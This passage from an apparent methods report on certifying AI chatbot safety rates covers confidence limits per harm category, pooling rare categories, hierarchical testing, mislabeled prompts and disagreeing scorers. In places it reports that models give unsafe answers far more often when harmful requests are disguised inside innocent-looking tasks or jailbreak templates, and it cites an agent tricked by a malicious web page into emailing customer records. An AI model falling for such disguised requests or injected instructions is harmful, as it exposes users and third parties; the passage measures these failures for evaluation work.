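Credentials such as passwords are among the most sensitive fields and also among the rarest. The calibration data contained between 0 and 22 credential fields, depending on the model and the data split. The formula for choosing a threshold cannot certify a limit below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration fields. With 22 fields, that is 4.3%, far above the intended 1%.

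If a role has too few fields to reach its limit, Rahman and colleagues pool it with the other high-risk roles, so that targets, credentials and commands share one threshold. The pooled group was large enough for a 1% limit with every model, and no credential violations occurred in the tests. This rule differs from merging categories to hide a bad result because it depends on the number of fields, not on how many failed.

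Pooling brings back the dilution problem on a smaller scale. GPT-4o's pool had about 500 fields, including 8 to 22 credentials. If 15 are credentials, they make up 3% of the pool, so a 1% limit on the pool's violation rate allows a rate of about 33% among credentials. The researchers therefore say that they controlled credential violations in the tests but did not certify the role separately. Even combining the roughly 91 credential fields from all six models would support a limit of only about 3% on their violation rate.

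Pooling the high-risk fields still has an advantage over setting a single limit for all fields. Credentials make up a larger share of the pool than of all fields, so the dilution bound is lower. The threshold for credentials also comes from other fields an attacker would want to control, rather than from harmless email text.

### Equal averages, different weak spots

Topic categories can hide the same kind of variation. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiagSafe, a benchmark of 3,489 prompts in Chinese and English. Its taxonomy has 11 categories, 34 subcategories and 84 labels. A language model judges each answer using a checklist specific to the prompt, and its judgments matched those of human experts on 95% of 236 sampled answers.

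The researchers tested 11 models without safety filters or system prompts, so the results describe the bare models and not the products built on them. Three of the models had nearly the same overall rate of unsafe answers:

| Category | Kimi-K2.6 | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 18.6% | 18.9% | 20.9% |
| Suicide, self-harm and dangerous health behaviors | 13.0% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
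| Intellectual property | 22.3% | 27.3% | 22.5% |
| Violent and illegal activities | 25.3% | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| Subcategory: animal welfare and regulated activities | 39.5% | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| Weapons of mass destruction and explosives | 16.1% | 18.8% | 13.7% |
| Subcategory: radiological and nuclear | 17.8% | 26.0% | 11.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate of the three models for self-harm but the lowest for weapons. The models were practically equal on violent and illegal activities, but they differed by 8.3 percentage points on the subcategory that covers animal abuse and gambling. All three also did much worse on that subcategory than on its parent category.

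Li and colleagues highlight the radiological and nuclear subcategory as having the largest disparity, but this finding rests on few answers. The percentages correspond to 8 unsafe answers out of 45 for Kimi-K2.6, 13 out of 50 for MiniMax-M3 and 5 out of 43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the three models had the same true rate, differences at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five, so it would be premature to rank the models on nuclear questions from these figures.

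The gap is much larger when the same topic is split by type of attack. Almost a third of DiagSafe's prompts hide a harmful request inside an elaborate, innocent-looking task, such as writing an article in a set format. The others ask directly or use standard jailbreak templates. In the child safety category, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave unsafe answers to 64.4% of the disguised prompts and 1.8% of the others. If disguised prompts made up 2% of the category's requests in real use, its overall failure rate would be about 3%, which would not reveal that most of the disguised requests succeeded.

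All 11 models had this weakness. Their overall rates of unsafe answers were 1.9 to 8.4 times as high for disguised prompts as for ordinary ones. Kimi-K3, which the researchers tested after the main experiment, gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of ordinary prompts and 53.5% of disguised ones.

Similar averages for two harms can also be uninformative. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on a joint test of AI agents in which the pass rates for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information were both about 35%. But the rates varied widely between models and scenarios, and the two categories contained different mixes of scenarios. Each model was run only once in each language, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

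In 2024, Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models with AIR-Bench 2024 and found that refusal rates varied within categories. Hate speech was the category that models refused most consistently. They mostly refused to write hate speech about age, but many seldom refused when the subject was genetic information, gender or occupation. Within the self-harm category, models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. Newer models have since replaced these models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

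In the same benchmark, Claude 3 Sonnet refused an average of 70% of requests involving automated decisions about people. It refused more than 90% of those about social scoring, profiling and insurance, but fewer than 20% of those about housing and employment.

### When a broad category is enough

A shorter list can still be better, because it is easier to explain to customers and regulators and its broader categories need fewer test prompts to reach a given limit. When Zeng and colleagues compared AIR-Bench with other benchmarks, they used their 45 mid-level categories instead of all 314, because very fine categories would have made the lists hard to match.

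Some developers also want to keep the details of their policies private. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese safety benchmark from 269 risk points in an internal policy but reported results for seven public categories. Their published data do not identify the risk point behind each prompt, so outsiders cannot check whether a category's failures come mostly from a single risk point.

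A broad category is not much of a problem if the groups inside it have similar failure rates. If the rates are all equal, the category's limit ε holds for every group. If no group's rate exceeds c times the category's rate, each group has a limit of c·ε, however small its share of the category.

In the DiagSafe results, the ratio c is fairly small for subcategories. The largest for any model is about 2.4. GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe answers to 7.8% of prompts about child grooming, compared with 3.3% for child safety as a whole. If no group had a higher ratio, a 0.5% limit on a category would imply a limit of 1.2% for each group, far below the 25% that the dilution bound allows for a group that makes up 2% of the category. But grooming prompts make up about a quarter of the child safety category, so their ratio could not have been much above four. Much smaller groups could have much higher ratios.

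How similar the rates are also depends on what the categories measure. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 121 models through 46 tests and compared each model's best and worst category within each test. The average gap was 16.8 percentage points in tests of safety alignment, which check how models handle harmful content, and 47.0 points in tests of jailbreak resistance. Combining topics therefore seems less risky than combining attack methods. Some of each gap is random variation, which tends to push the best and worst scores apart.

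Testers can check whether groups of prompts within a category have similar failure rates by choosing the groups in advance and counting the failures in each. Suppose a category has five failures in 1,000 prompts, and 20 of those prompts belong to a chosen group. If the group has the same failure rate as the rest of the category, each failure has a 2% chance of being in that group. Two or more of the five would be in the group in only about 0.4% of tests, so finding two would be strong evidence that the group is worse than the rest. The same finding would be much weaker evidence if the testers had chosen the group after reading the failures.

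When there are more failures, a chi-squared test can compare several groups at once. It measures how far the number of failures in each group is from the number expected if every group had the same failure rate. In DiagSafe, MiniMax-M3 gave unsafe answers to 32 of 85 copyright prompts, 8 of 31 trademark and patent prompts, and 5 of 49 trade secret prompts. Equal rates would give about 23, 8 and 13. A discrepancy this large would occur by chance about three times in 1,000, so the overall figure of 27.3% for intellectual property hides a real difference between the groups.

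The same test finds no clear difference among the model's four weapons subcategories, even though their rates range from 14.9% to 26.0%. The true rates may still differ, because the test can easily miss a real difference with 50 to 74 prompts per subcategory. If a category has no failures, the test can't detect any difference, so it is least useful for the safest systems.

A stricter check is to set a maximum failure rate for a group in advance, then show that the group's own upper bound does not exceed it. Splitting a category with no failures into groups barely lowers the limit for each group unless testers add prompts. If a category has 1,000 prompts and no failures, its 95% upper limit, calculated for that category alone, is 0.30%. This implies a limit of 15% for a group that makes up 2% of the category. Calculating the limit from the group's own 20 prompts lowers it only to 14%. To show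 with 95% confidence that the group fails at most 1% of the time, testers need 299 prompts from that group with no failures.

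## What finer categories cost in test data

Splitting a broad category exposes weak groups inside it, but gives the new categories higher limits unless testers add prompts. If testers replace the 12 categories with 314, the number at the lowest level of AIR-Bench 2024, and keep the same 12,000 prompts, each category has about 38 prompts. If the chatbot gives no unsafe answers, the joint 95% limit rises from 0.55% to about 21%.

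### More limits, fewer prompts behind each

Under the union bound, a category with n_k prompts and no failures gets a limit of 1 − (δ/K)^(1/n_k). When the limit is small, this is nearly

ln(K/δ) / n_k.

Each category's limit grows with the logarithm of the number of categories, K, because all the limits have to hold together and each gets a smaller part of the error budget as K rises. Going from 12 categories to 314 raises ln(K/δ) from 5.5 to 8.7, a factor of 1.6. The number of prompts in a category, n_k, has a stronger effect because the limit is roughly inversely proportional to it. A drop from 1,000 prompts to 38 multiplies the limit by about 26, or slightly less once the limit is too large for the approximation.

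Dividing the error budget among more categories does little harm by itself, since testers with 1,000 prompts in each of the 314 categories would get a limit of 0.87%. With only 38 prompts in a category, the limit would be 13% even if the category kept a twelfth of the budget.

For the same reason, splitting one category hardly affects the others. Suppose testers split self-harm into two categories of 500 prompts each, for a total of 13. The limit for each of the eleven untouched categories rises from 0.548% to 0.556%, while the limit for each half of self-harm is 1.1%. Testers can therefore split only the categories they worry about.

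Keeping the limit at 0.55% in all 314 categories requires 1,596 clean prompts per category, or about 500,000 in total, which is 42 times the size of the original test. Dividing the error budget more cleverly can't reduce the total by much, because a category with 38 clean prompts would have a limit of 7.6% even if it were the only one in the certificate.

### The discount for a perfect result

Testers can get that 7.6% for all 314 categories at once if the whole test has no failures. As before, let p_k be the true failure rate in category k. The probability that every prompt in every category passes is

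(1 − p_1)^n_1 × (1 − p_2)^n_2 × … × (1 − p_K)^n_K.

Since 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−S), where

S = n_1·p_1 + n_2·p_2 + … + n_K·p_K.

If S is larger than ln(1/δ), a perfect result has a probability below δ. Testers who see one can therefore state that S is at most ln(1/δ), and the statement will be false with probability at most δ. None of the terms in S is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Hence

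p_k ≤ ln(1/δ) / n_k for every category at once.

The formula no longer includes the number of categories. At 95% confidence the numerator is 3.0, which gives a limit of about 8% for 38 prompts (7.6% without the approximation). This is lower than the union bound's limit because only a perfect score on the whole test can now produce a false statement, whereas the union bound allows for each of the 314 categories separately looking better than it is. The 0.30% limit that Bishop and Povyakalo's reactor formula gave for twelve categories is another case of this shortcut.

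| Categories | Prompts in each | Limit from the union bound, no failures | Limit from the zero-failure shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,000 | 0.55% | 0.30% |
| 44 | 272 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 314 | 38 | 21% | 7.6% |
| 1,200 | 10 | 64% | 26% |
| 12,000 | 1 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The limit on S is also more informative than the separate limits. S, the number of failures testers should expect if they repeat the test with fresh prompts, is at most 3.0. A category with a failure rate of 1% contributes 0.38 to S, so at most seven of the 314 categories can have a rate of 1% or more, though the shortcut does not identify which ones.

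This calculation no longer holds if the test produces even one unsafe answer. The natural fix is to use the total number of failures across all categories. The 95% limit on S is then 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two, 7.8 with three and 9.2 with four. Dividing by n_k as before gives limits that hold for every category together, but a failure in any category now raises the limit in all the others, including those with no failures. For a category with no failures, the union bound gives the equivalent of 5.5 when there are 12 categories and 8.7 when there are 314, regardless of failures elsewhere. It therefore gives clean categories a tighter limit from the second failure onward with 12 categories, and from the fourth with 314. If one of the 314 categories produces ten failures and the rest are clean, the total-count method gives the other 313 a limit of about 45%, compared with 21% from the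 union bound.

Perfect results are also rare in large tests. A chatbot that fails on 0.1% of prompts, which is good enough for AILuminate's top grade, has about a 1 in 160,000 chance of completing 12,000 prompts without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the chance is 30%.

Testers can't choose the method with the lower limits after seeing the results, because each method may already use the full 5% chance of error. To keep both methods available, they can allot 2.5% to each in advance. For 314 categories, this raises the limit after a perfect result from 7.6% to about 9%, and the union bound's limit for a clean category from 21% to 22%. These increases seem small given that they provide a safe fallback.

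### Why the splitting cannot go down to single prompts

If categories were split until each contained a single prompt, every prompt would have its own failure rate and its own limit. Testers can submit a given prompt 299 times, and if every answer is safe, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1%. But these tests don't limit the failure rates of untested prompts, which include nearly everything users will type.

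Suppose one chatbot has a 10% chance of answering any prompt unsafely, while another always fails on a randomly scattered tenth of prompts and never on the rest. If no prompt is repeated in the test, the results for both look the same, with about 10% failures and no visible pattern. But the true failure rate for a new prompt is 10% for the first chatbot and either 0% or 100% for the second.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves what follows from this ambiguity. Suppose a method gives an interval for the failure probability of each new case, and the interval is correct for 95% of cases whatever the distribution of the data. Then the interval must also contain the actual outcome, coded as 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. For the first chatbot, at least half of the intervals have to reach 100%, and their average width is at least 75 percentage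 points. If the chatbot failed on each prompt with a probability of only 1%, the average width would still be at least 10 points. Neither figure falls as the test grows. (The theorem assumes that no particular case has a positive probability of turning up. That is an idealisation for text, but a close one for long prompts.)

Barber's condition allows the interval to be wrong for one case in twenty. A guarantee for each individual input is harder still. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) recount the basic result, which Vovk proved in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014. It applies to methods that predict a range for a number, such as a patient's change in blood pressure. If the range must have its promised coverage for every possible patient under every distribution, its average length is infinite for almost every patient,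 except those whose exact profile has a positive probability of recurring.

One compromise is to guarantee coverage for every group above a certain size. A doctor might ask for 95% coverage in any group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, however the group is defined. Raising the overall coverage to 99.5% achieves this, because the dilution bound then limits the miss rate in any such group to at most 0.5% / 0.1, or 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can give essentially shorter ranges, on average, than this crude solution.

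Restricting the groups avoids this problem. With a fixed list of non-overlapping categories, testers can calibrate each one separately. For more complex collections of groups, Barber and colleagues measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases from which the collection can pick out every possible subset. Useful guarantees are possible if the VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration cases in the smallest permitted group. If it is more than about twice the size of the whole sample, no method improves on the crude solution. The 4,095 combinations of twelve harm categories have a VC dimension of only 11, whereas the VC dimension of the collection of all possible groups of prompts has no upper limit.

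Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend this to overlapping groups that the user names in advance. Their method reaches the target coverage in every group, on average over calibration samples, and exceeds it by at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of cases).

With 12,000 calibration cases and 12 equal groups, the excess is at most 1.2 percentage points. With 314 equal groups, the formula gives 820 points, so it no longer rules out prediction sets that are far too cautious. A randomised version of the method hits the target exactly but can still produce large sets. In Deng and colleagues' method for overlapping groups, the margin of error depends on √(log(G)/n), where G is the number of groups and n is the number of cases in the group. As in the union bound, the margin grows with more groups and with fewer cases in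 each.

Statisticians can conclude more from the same data if they assume that similar cases have similar outcomes, because they can then use results from one case to estimate another. This assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because two requests for much the same thing can have very different failure rates. In the DiagSafe results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rarely failed on ordinary child safety prompts but usually failed on disguised ones.

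### Stopping where the data run out

How finely the data will let testers divide the categories depends partly on where the failures fall, which testers don't know before the test. They can instead fix a tree of categories in advance and let the results determine how far down each branch the certificate goes.

The method comes from *Hierarchical testing of variable importance* (Meinshausen, 2008). Meinshausen wanted to find which of many correlated variables influence an outcome. When the variables are too alike to separate, a test may still show that a cluster of them matters, so the procedure starts with all of them and moves to smaller clusters while the evidence still supports an effect. It suits genetics, where neighbouring markers are often inherited together. *Efficient Multiple Testing Adjustment for Hierarchical Inference* (Renaux and Bühlmann, 2021) applies a variant to yeast colonies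 with 4,410 genetic markers.

In a safety test, large groups are easier to certify because they contain more prompts. Suppose the tolerance is 2% for every group. The tree has the whole test at the top, then 12 categories of 1,000 prompts, 24 subcategories of 500 and 48 small groups of 250. Each group's share of the 5% error budget is proportional to the number of small groups it contains. The whole test gets 5%, a category 0.42%, a subcategory 0.21% and a small group 0.10%.

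Testers begin at the top. For each group they calculate how likely it would be to see so few failures if the true rate were 2%. If that probability is no higher than the group's part of the budget, they certify the group and go on to the groups directly below it. Otherwise they stop on that branch. Here is a hypothetical result with 17 failures, 5 in self-harm and 12 in weapons:

| Group | Prompts | Failures | Chance of so few failures at a 2% rate | Part of the error budget | Decision |
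|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 12,000 | 17 | practically zero | 5% | Certify |
| Self-harm | 1,000 | 5 | 0.006% | 0.42% | Certify |
| Suicide | 500 | 0 | 0.004% | 0.21% | Certify |
| Suicide, direct requests | 250 | 0 | 0.64% | 0.10% | Stop |
| Suicide, requests inside a story | 250 | 0 | 0.64% | 0.10% | Stop |
| Eating disorders | 500 | 5 | 6.5% | 0.21% | Stop |
| Weapons | 1,000 | 12 | 3.8% | 0.42% | Stop |

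On the self-harm branch, the certificate extends down to the suicide category. The two small groups below it had perfect scores, but a group at that depth needs at least 340 prompts to pass, even with no failures, so 250 were too few. The eating disorders category remains uncertified even though its observed rate of 1% is below the tolerance. Operators should be told this, because the certified figure for self-harm as a whole doesn't show it.

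Testing at every level does not use up the 5% budget more than once, because the stopping rule lets testers certify a group only after certifying every group above it. A group is bad if its true failure rate is above 2%. If testers certify any bad group, they must also have certified the highest bad group on that branch. The highest bad groups on different branches do not overlap and together contain at most all 48 small groups, so their parts of the budget add up to at most 5%.

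*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (Goeman and Solari, 2010) gives a similar proof for Meinshausen's setting, where a cluster has no influence exactly when none of its parts has any. Failure rates do not satisfy the corresponding condition, because a category can meet the tolerance while one of its subcategories does not, but the argument above does not need it.

Testing all 85 groups in this tree with equal parts of the budget would require 369 clean prompts in each. Testing in tree order requires 272 for a category and 306 for a subcategory. The saving is useful but limited, because the tree only reduces the effect of having many limits and can't put more prompts into a small group. The tree can also keep testers from reaching a subcategory that would have passed the equal-budget test. If all 12 weapons failures are in one subcategory, the other has 500 clean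 prompts, enough to pass that test, but testers never reach it because weapons as a whole did not pass.

Some of the budget can be reused. In Goeman and Solari's improved version, once a group at the lowest level has passed, its share goes to the groups still open. Reusing the budget of groups that did not pass is riskier. Renaux and Bühlmann propose such a rule. In their example with a single successful branch, every test below the top gets half the full budget. Applied to failure rates, this rule could lead to tests of one bad group at each of three levels, each with a 2.5% chance of passing. If the three tests used separate prompts, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 7.3%, more than the 5% allowed.

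Testers who would rather have a fixed list can merge small categories before the test, as Rahman and colleagues did with rare credential fields.

### Fine lists as instructions for writing prompts

So far the pool of prompts has been fixed, and a finer list of categories has only divided it into smaller groups. But many developers now generate prompts by having a language model work through a taxonomy, so the list also determines which prompts exist.

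*HaloGuard 1.0*, a July 2026 report from the company Astroware AI, bases its main argument for very fine categories on how well the generated prompts cover the range of possible requests. HaloGuard is a filter that checks users' requests before they reach a chatbot. Its developers wrote 46 policies with 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, and generated about 1.26 million training and test prompts from them. They argue that a model given a broad instruction keeps producing a few typical requests, while a separate instruction for each subcategory forces it to cover the whole range. They conclude that how finely the categories are divided limits how complete the coverage can be. They also pair each harmful subcategory with harmless requests that use similar words, such as arson with fire investigation, which is only possible if the harmful subcategory is narrow.

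A simple calculation supports the first part of the argument. Suppose a generator given the instruction "privacy violations" writes a certain kind of request only once in 1,000 prompts, and the chatbot fails on 10% of such requests. A test of 1,000 privacy prompts then has less than a 10% chance of finding any of these failures. If testers instead divide the category into 26 subcategories, one of which is this kind of request, and generate 38 prompts for each, the total number of prompts is almost the same, but the chance of finding at least one of these failures rises to 98%.

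Direct evidence from HaloGuard is weaker. Its smaller version had an average F1 score of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing filter. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. But HaloGuard also differs from its competitors in its base model, its paired harmless prompts and its training data in 46 languages. The main results don't include a version trained on the same amount of data from a coarser list, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the 2,940 subcategories.

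Other results in the report suggest that coverage depends on more than resolution. The developers added handwritten prompts for problems they had not reached by working through the taxonomy, including requests in which the user adopts a persona. In a multilingual test, the smaller version wrongly flagged 68.5% of the safe prompts in Indic languages, compared with 22.1% in English. A finer list of topics adds variety in topic but does not by itself add variety in language or style, which the developers had to build in separately.

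A list that is fine enough to generate good prompts is usually too fine to certify. HaloGuard's test set has 10,451 prompts for 2,940 subcategories, an average of fewer than four each. If a subcategory has four test prompts and no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is 53% when it is certified alone and 94% when all 2,940 are certified jointly. The developers acknowledge the problem of small subcategories, so they generate a target number of prompts for each and repeat examples from the smallest. Repetition can help when training a filter, but repeating a test prompt does not add an independent case.

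Testers can write prompts at one level of the taxonomy and state limits at a higher one. A privacy category with 26 subcategories of 38 prompts each has nearly 1,000 prompts, so with no failures its limit in the twelve-category certificate is still about 0.55%. A broad category's limit holds only for the mix of prompts in the test, which here is an equal mix of the 26 subcategories.

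## How prompts and responses are assigned to categories

A prompt counts as a privacy prompt because a writer, an annotator or a language model labeled it as one. The certificate's limit holds for prompts with that label, but readers will usually take it to cover privacy requests in general, and the two groups rarely match exactly.

### What a wrong label does to a limit

Let G be the true category, here all requests that really concern privacy, and G′ the requests labeled as privacy. When the system fails on a true privacy request, the request either carries the privacy label or sits in some other category. Failures with the label number at most all the failures in G′. Failures without it can't outnumber the mislabeled requests. In probabilities,

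P(failure and G) ≤ P(failure and G′) + P(G but not G′).

Dividing by P(G) gives

failure rate in G ≤ failure rate in G′ × P(G′)/P(G) + fraction of G labeled as something else.

Suppose G and G′ are equally large, the certificate limits the failure rate on G′ to 0.55%, and 3% of true privacy requests carry another label. The guarantee is then only that the system fails on at most 3.55% of true privacy requests. The failure rate could be that high only if the system failed on every mislabeled request, which is unlikely, but the privacy results alone can't rule it out. Testing more privacy prompts would barely help, because it would reduce only the 0.55%.

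In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove the equal-size version for fairness rules, such as requiring a classifier to approve the same proportion of people in every group. A classifier that meets the rule on unreliable group labels can violate it on the true groups by at most the mislabeled fraction.

A simultaneous certificate can do better, because the mislabeled requests are in categories that have their own limits. Which categories they are in can matter more than how many there are. Suppose 30 of 1,000 true privacy requests are labeled "nonviolent crimes". If that category also has 1,000 requests and a limit of 0.55%, at most 5.5 of its requests fail on average, and so at most 5.5 of the 30 do. The guarantee for privacy improves from 3.55% to 1.1%, and it would stay at 1.1% even if 300 privacy requests had been labeled "nonviolent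 crimes". But if the 30 are spread over six categories, five in each, the system could fail on all of them without exceeding any limit, and the guarantee returns to 3.55%.

A label can also be too broad. If it covers every true privacy request along with many others, the second term is zero and the first becomes the dilution bound. When only 13% of the cases with a label belong to the true category, a 0.55% limit on the label's failure rate allows a failure rate of up to 4.2% in the true category.

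To estimate the mislabeled fraction, experts can relabel a random sample of prompts without looking at the system's answers. They have to sample from the whole test, because checking only prompts labeled as privacy would miss privacy prompts filed under other categories. With 12 equal categories, they need to relabel about 2,400 prompts to find 200 that truly concern privacy. If six of those 200 have another label, the 95% upper limit on the mislabeled fraction is 5.8%, and the guarantee for privacy is about 6.4% unless the testers also use the limits for neighboring categories. The relabeling has its own 5% chance of error, so the combined confidence is 90% unless the testers reserve part of the allowed error for it.

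### How well people and models agree on labels

Language models now do much of this sorting. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses one to classify reports of real AI failures. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Two reviewers independently read reports of 10 incidents and classified each by severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, and the domains and subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, and the study scored the models against those labels.

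The reviewers often disagreed. The study measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance. It penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU risk level.

Several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, domain and cause. On subdomains, the models that fell short did so by about one incident in ten, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample this small. The models did worst on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After the team added five clarifications to the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level on all five schemes. It also gave the same label in 94% of repeated runs, compared with 69% for the smaller Claude Haiku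 4.5.

These results probably overstate the models' performance. Opus 4.6 proposed the clarifications after the team asked it to read the models' reasoning on the same 10 incidents, especially where their ratings differed from the consensus. The team plans to hold back other incidents for later checks. The comparison is also uneven. A consensus reduces the effect of individual reviewers' quirks, so a model can agree with the consensus more often than two reviewers agree with each other without being better than either of them.

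In two other studies, a model agreed with individual people more closely than the people agreed with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports an average kappa between model and human of 0.69 for injuries from autonomous vehicles and 0.81 for chatbot incidents, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between humans, although each figure rests on only three to six pairs of raters. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports that, in labeling how organizations responded to AI incidents, a model agreed more closely with either of two annotators than they did with each other. Agreement between the annotators was substantial overall, but their kappa was only 0.17 for one subcategory, conflict-of-interest protections. High overall agreement can therefore hide a badly defined category, just as a low average failure rate can hide a group with a high one.

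Annotators tend to agree least on prompts near the border between categories. Annotators of *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), a set of Arabic prompts in seven harm categories, reached a kappa of 0.81 and disagreed mainly about how to separate bullying, harassment, hate speech and harming others.

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) show that labels can be much more accurate for some categories than for others. Three language models voted on which of 20 security risks each of 6,639 incidents belonged to, and people checked a sample. Of the labels checked, 93% were right for prompt injection, but only 13% were right for weaknesses in vector databases, which many chatbots use to look up documents. The models confused these weaknesses with poisoned training data and general data-integrity problems. The figure was 31% for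 the exposure of hidden instructions, because attackers often expose those instructions to write a better injection, and one incident then fits both descriptions. There were only 323 precision checks across all 20 risks, so some of these percentages are very rough.

A published agreement figure may not apply to the category or language that a certificate covers. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined 21 resources with material in Hausa, Swahili or French. Some collections reported agreement only for all their languages combined, and the figure was most often missing for the language with the fewest resources.

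### The same category under different scorers

A category's definition also affects which answers count as failures. An answer that explains how data breaches expose private information is a privacy failure under one set of instructions and acceptable under another.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much this matters. They used five safety benchmarks (HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions) whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies. Each benchmark has a prompt set and a scorer, which is a judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold. They ran 13 open models on every prompt set and scored every answer with all five scorers, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

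On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer marked nearly every answer unsafe. For the same answers, the unsafe rate was about 45% with StrongREJECT's scorer, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. JailbreakBench counts only specific harmful details, while ForbiddenQuestions counts almost anything that resembles an answer. Across the experiment, a model's unsafe rate varied more when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed the same (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed the same (9.9 points). The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive.

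They also checked whether a category name means the same thing in different benchmarks. If it does, the models' rankings on that category should be similar across two benchmarks, and more similar than their rankings on two different categories within one benchmark. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
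|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

With only 13 models, the margins in the first seven rows, unlike those in the last three, are too small to separate the categories that pass from those that fail. A model may look good on privacy in one benchmark and mediocre in another, so a certificate for "privacy" means little without the scorer's instructions.

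Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe the category analysis as exploratory. They matched categories by name, so categories with the same name may contain different kinds of requests. They also treated each scorer as a whole, so they can't separate the effect of the judge model from that of its instructions or threshold.

Human judges have similar trouble with some categories. For *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, pairs of annotators judged whether answers were harmful. Their agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. The average kappa was 0.31, but it was only 0.09 for the category "pity". When a fifth rater settled the disputed cases, the overall harm rate rose from 17.5% to 23.6%.

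### Cases that belong in several categories

A request for a stranger's bank details concerns both privacy and fraud. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 32,460 conversations in the GuardZoo benchmark into 15 harm categories, and 35% of the unsafe examples belong to more than one. Three language models labeled every conversation. All three gave the same verdict and categories for only 62%, and human annotators decided the rest.

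How much overlap testers find depends on who does the labeling. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used a single safety filter, Llama Guard 3, to sort prompts into seven classes. The filter nearly always assigned only one class. In the commercially usable part of their data, only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe labels (0.05%) carry two classes, although some of the prompts come from the same sources as GuardZoo's.

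If testers count a prompt in every category it is labeled with, the separate limits remain valid, and the union bound still combines them because it allows for dependence. The zero-failure shortcut also works for each category, because if even one category exceeded its limit, a test with no failures would be improbable enough. The shortcut's limit on the total S no longer holds, because a prompt shared by two categories would count twice.

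If requests can belong to more than one category, the guarantee no longer covers changes in the mix of requests. Suppose a third of requests concern only privacy, a third only fraud, and a third both. The system fails on 1% of the requests with one label and on none of those with two. Each category then has a failure rate of 0.5%, but the overall rate is 0.67%, higher than in either category. If users stop sending requests that concern both, the failure rate in each category doubles to 1%.

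When requests can have more than one label, the weighted sum w_1·u_1 + … + w_K·u_K is still an upper limit on the overall failure rate for the mix in the test, but the shares w_k add up to more than 1. If 35% of requests had exactly two labels and the rest had one, a limit of 0.55% for each of the twelve categories would give an overall limit of 0.74%.

Testers can restore a partition by treating each combination of labels as its own category, for example privacy only, fraud only, and both. All the earlier results then apply. But twelve labels allow 4,095 combinations, and each one that occurs needs its own test prompts.

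An easier solution is to give every case one main label. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) does this for some harms that agents cause through tools, classifying them by root cause rather than surface behavior. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into emailing out customer records, a root-cause rule puts the case under prompt injection, while a rule based on consequences would put it under privacy.

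This gives a valid partition but changes what "privacy" covers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 requests that involve privacy have fraud as their main label. The privacy limit of 0.55% then applies only to the other 700, and by itself it guarantees only that at most 30.4% of all 1,000 fail. If fraud has 1,000 requests and its own limit of 0.55%, the two limits together lower that bound to about 0.94%. An operator assessing privacy therefore needs both limits and the rule that divided the cases. Testers should fix that rule before seeing any results, because moving a few failures between categories can make either one look safe.

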